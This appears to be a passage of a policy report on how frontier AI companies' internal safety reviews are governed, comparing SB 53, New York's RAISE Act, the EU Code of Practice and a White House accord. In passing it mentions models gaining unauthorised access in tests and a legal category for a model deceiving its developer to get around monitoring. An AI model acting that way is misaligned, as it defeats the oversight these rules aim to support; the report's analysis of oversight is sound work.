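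Google DeepMind does worse than xAI in one scoring and better in the other because the two scorings measure different things. SaferAI looked for named officers, committees and auditors. Three of the four governance indicators in the index concern whistleblowing, so a good grade reveals little about who can stop a release. The index addresses that question separately, recommending that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind appoint a risk executive and arrange independent audits.

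SaferAI scored promises, which a company may not keep. xAI received 75% for its commitments to staff who report problems, although Devin Kim alleges that it fired him for doing so. A score may also be too low if a company has good auditors but never mentions them. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%. Some of the scores are out of date because Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have since replaced or revised their policies. Anthropic's 49% is for a version that still included its old promise to pause.

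No study measures whether internal audit, embedded assessors or a decision register reduces the harm that AI companies cause. *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges that the theories behind its proposals do not establish that the proposals will work. The trial at Anthropic found real flaws, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether any of them would have led to an incident.

Counting incidents would not settle the question soon, because there are few frontier companies, serious incidents are rare, and a company that looks harder will find more of them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases of unauthorised access, and later a fourth. Its record would have looked better if it had not searched. A company could get evidence sooner by testing the auditors. It could put a harmless model into internal use without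 a review and measure how long they take to find it.

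## What laws and government agreements require of internal review

Until recently, a company that skipped its own safety review usually violated only its own policy. Since January 2026, doing so may also violate California law, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also regulates the most capable models, and its code of practice describes one way for developers to comply. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Neither the accord nor any of these laws requires a company to get government approval before it releases a model.

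| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the law behind it is in force | Voluntary |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Six companies |
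| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Partly covered | Not defined |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No protection in the Act | Lists non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Fines under the EU's AI Act | None |

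### Making a company follow its own policy

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for catastrophic risks. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews test results and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The company must also explain how its internal governance ensures that staff follow these processes. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

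California's SB 53 leaves nearly all the content of a large developer's framework to the developer. It does not limit what a model may be able to do, require an independent safety team or give anyone the power to refuse a release. But a large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

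The law therefore deals with bypass much better than with the other ways review can fail. Skipping a review that the framework requires is now illegal. A coverage gap is usually legal, although the ten subjects close some obvious ones. Overruling is legal whenever the framework allows it, as OpenAI's does.

Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Labelling a model "experimental" does not remove this requirement, because deployment means making the model available to a third party. Google's first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been covered if the model was above the compute threshold. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model is exempt, and a company might try to describe a public preview that way.

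The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. Large developers will pay for the office and file a statement with it every two years, naming their main owners and three people who can answer official questions. These contacts don't need to have any authority over models, so the statement may not identify who approves a release.

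According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final Act. Both changes matter for review and leave the Act weaker than earlier drafts.

### Who must be responsible under the EU Code

The EU is much more specific about who does what inside a company. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with systemic risk, meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could seriously affect the EU. It divides responsibility for these risks four ways.

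| Responsibility | Who has it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent council | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risks their work creates, and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | Help with risk management, check it and carry out risk assessments |
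| Assurance | A chief auditor or someone similar, supported by internal audit staff | Report to the board or council on whether the process is adequate |

This is close to the three lines of defence, with the board added at the top. Most importantly, the monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research or product development. Meta's chief AI officer, who leads the model builders, therefore could not fill the role, nor could a Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic who also built models.

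A company that follows the whole arrangement is presumed to meet this part of the Code. It can propose a different one, but must then show that responsibilities are clear at every level. The Code also requires the company to give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment on responsibilities does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release, and does not set out what happens if that executive and the head of research disagree.

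Several other parts of the Code would help a company find skipped reviews. Developers must run quick evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, and a full risk assessment before putting it on the EU market. If they deliberately change a model in a way that seriously undermines the earlier assessment, for instance by giving it new tools, they must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed their own framework, and record every departure and the reasons for it.

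That annual check is close to a compulsory search for bypasses. Its weakness is that the company does the searching itself. The Code's rule on sending frameworks to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, also does not mention the check's results. Companies must still keep track of their key decisions about risk, so that the AI Office can ask to see them.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and PPC Land reported that Meta declined. The EU's AI Act still applies to companies that do not sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

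### Six companies and the White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is much shorter than the other three texts. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The White House now lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft did not sign it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

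On 3 December the White House met the companies and announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. Its board committee should also aim to meet by then to review compliance.

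The order of these dates is slightly awkward, because companies must hire auditors up to a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will check. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards demanding, but a company could also choose an auditor who seems likely to accept weak ones. The Accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe how to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

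The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, including its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The four commitments do not require companies to publish anything, so a company could meet every deadline without outsiders learning what its auditor found.

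California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law must register and may not evaluate their own earlier work. Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, and his order raises the possibility of stationing state-approved auditors inside frontier companies. But the laws do not require AI companies to have an audit, and the registration rules will take effect too late to cover the auditors hired under the Accord this December.

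### What the thresholds mean for parallel teams

California and New York count the computing power used to train each model, not the total used by a company, so a company's internal organisation can determine whether these laws apply. If two teams each train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, both models fall below the laws' threshold of 10²⁶, but a single model trained with the same total would exceed it.

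| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team's model | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Second team's model | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| One merged run | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| First team's model after further training with 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

If the company has no other models, keeping the two teams separate leaves it outside both state laws. Merging their runs brings it under both as soon as training starts, because the laws cover anyone who has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold. Counting each model separately makes sense because a model's abilities depend on its own training, not on the company's other training runs. But in this case the laws require less review for two models than for one, even though two models need more.

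The last row shows how a model can pass the threshold after its original training run. Both states add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. If the two teams start from the same base model, all of its compute counts towards each team's model. With a shared base of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a team that adds 5 × 10²⁵ passes the states' threshold, and a team that adds 3 × 10²⁵ does not. Someone in the company must therefore know what each model was built from, which Huawei's teams were accused of concealing, and keep a running total of its compute.

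In the EU, the threshold also applies to a model's cumulative training compute. Freshfields explains that a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Microsoft's fine-tuning rule uses the same fraction.

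The EU presumes that a model above its training compute threshold poses a systemic risk, but a developer can argue that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Neither state law lets officials designate an efficient but dangerous model in this way, though California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

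California and New York add up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a large group cannot avoid the $500 million threshold by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. Their definitions do not add up affiliates' training compute, so two sister companies that each trained a model using 6 × 10²⁵ operations would both be below the compute threshold.

Partnerships are harder to classify. An investor or supplier counts as an affiliate only if it controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. In the EU, a consortium's coordinator is typically responsible for a model the consortium builds. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it gives the model to a partner for use in the partner's products, even if no customer has seen it yet. If such a law had covered GPT-4 in 2022, OpenAI would probably have had to publish its risk assessments by the time it gave Microsoft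 the model for Bing, unless it did so mainly for evaluation. But the law would not have required Microsoft to wait for the joint safety board.

### Models used only inside the company

The California and New York laws apply even to models that a developer never releases. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while New York's office must agree to the change.

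These duties depend on two vague words, "extensively" and "any". A company must describe how it reviews a model before using it "extensively", but neither law defines the term. One company might consider use by 50 researchers extensive, while another might apply the term only to use by 5,000 employees. The state also receives a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that has not assessed a model may have nothing to send. Skipping the assessment would be a violation if the company's framework required one, but officials might not find out.

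The summaries are confidential, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. Confidentiality is sensible for details that would help an attacker. But an official who receives a summary needs to know which models staff are using, when they started, what systems those models can access and who approved the use, and neither law requires these details. Anthropic published more about Model 2 in its reports than California requires companies to publish about an unreleased model.

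EU law is less clear about models used only inside a company. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps researchers try out ideas is probably outside the rules, and one used internally to decide customers' insurance claims is probably covered. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products could reasonably be classified either way.

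The Commission may still hear about a model before its release, because developers must notify it within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that one will. Signatories of the Code must also take account of models they are developing or using when they write their frameworks. But they need not give the AI Office a full report on a model until they put it on the market, and by then staff may have been using it for months.

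### Staff who report a skipped review

Outsiders will rarely see a company bypass its internal review, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. The protection also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule.

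Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and must update anyone who files a report every month on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any report in which they are accused. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This standard is hard to meet, which helps people who claim, as Devin Kim does about xAI, that a company fired them for raising safety concerns.

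The whistleblower protection for safety staff may not cover an ordinary engineer who notices that a team has launched an unreviewed model, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The EU Code lists non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, but signatories remain subject to the EU's separate directive on whistleblowers.

### Do the laws make bypass costly?

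In the early field studies, product teams ignored ethics reviewers because they had no obligation to listen. A reviewer at a large developer in California can now tell a product manager that launching without the required review would be illegal. The company's lawyers have a reason to support the reviewer, and executives who make misleading statements about the framework commit a second violation. The legal requirement should matter most where the framework is precise, because "the Safety Advisory Group must review every model" is much easier to enforce than "staff may consult the group".

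One argument against such laws is that they encourage companies to promise less. A company can be fined for breaking its own numerical limit, but needs only to publish a justification to delete it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and in June xAI removed its limit on lying. Both changes came after SB 53 took effect, though there is no evidence that the law caused either, and Anthropic gave other reasons. A company can also satisfy much of the law with good paperwork, and may comply in full even if executives read a reviewer's objection, record it carefully and launch anyway.

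The fines in the state laws are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest covered by the main duties, earns $1 million in about 18 hours. SB 53 does not specify whether using an unreviewed model for 100 days is one violation or many. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is large enough to influence a decision about a launch date.

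The laws probably make companies less likely to skip internal review outright, since few executives want to break a written commitment to release a model a few days sooner. They do little to stop a determined chief executive who has read the review and disagrees with it from releasing the model anyway. Requiring each framework to name who can refuse a release would place almost no burden on companies and would make the existing duties easier to enforce.

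### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have been penalised under SB 53 yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law mainly requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

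California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but apparently on older legal grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describe claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and neither mentions SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

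It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The EU Code is clearer, since it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a signatory must report within five days.

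In both places, the time limit for reporting starts only when the company learns what happened, so a company with poor monitoring gets longer to report. OpenAI took a week to discover the Hugging Face attack, and that week would not have counted toward the limit.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, breaking voluntary commitments, possibly including those in the White House Accord, could become riskier. From January 2027, California must report each year on the incidents and whistleblower complaints that officials have reviewed. The reports will give combined figures without names, so the public may learn how often reviewers and their colleagues reported concerns, but not at which companies.
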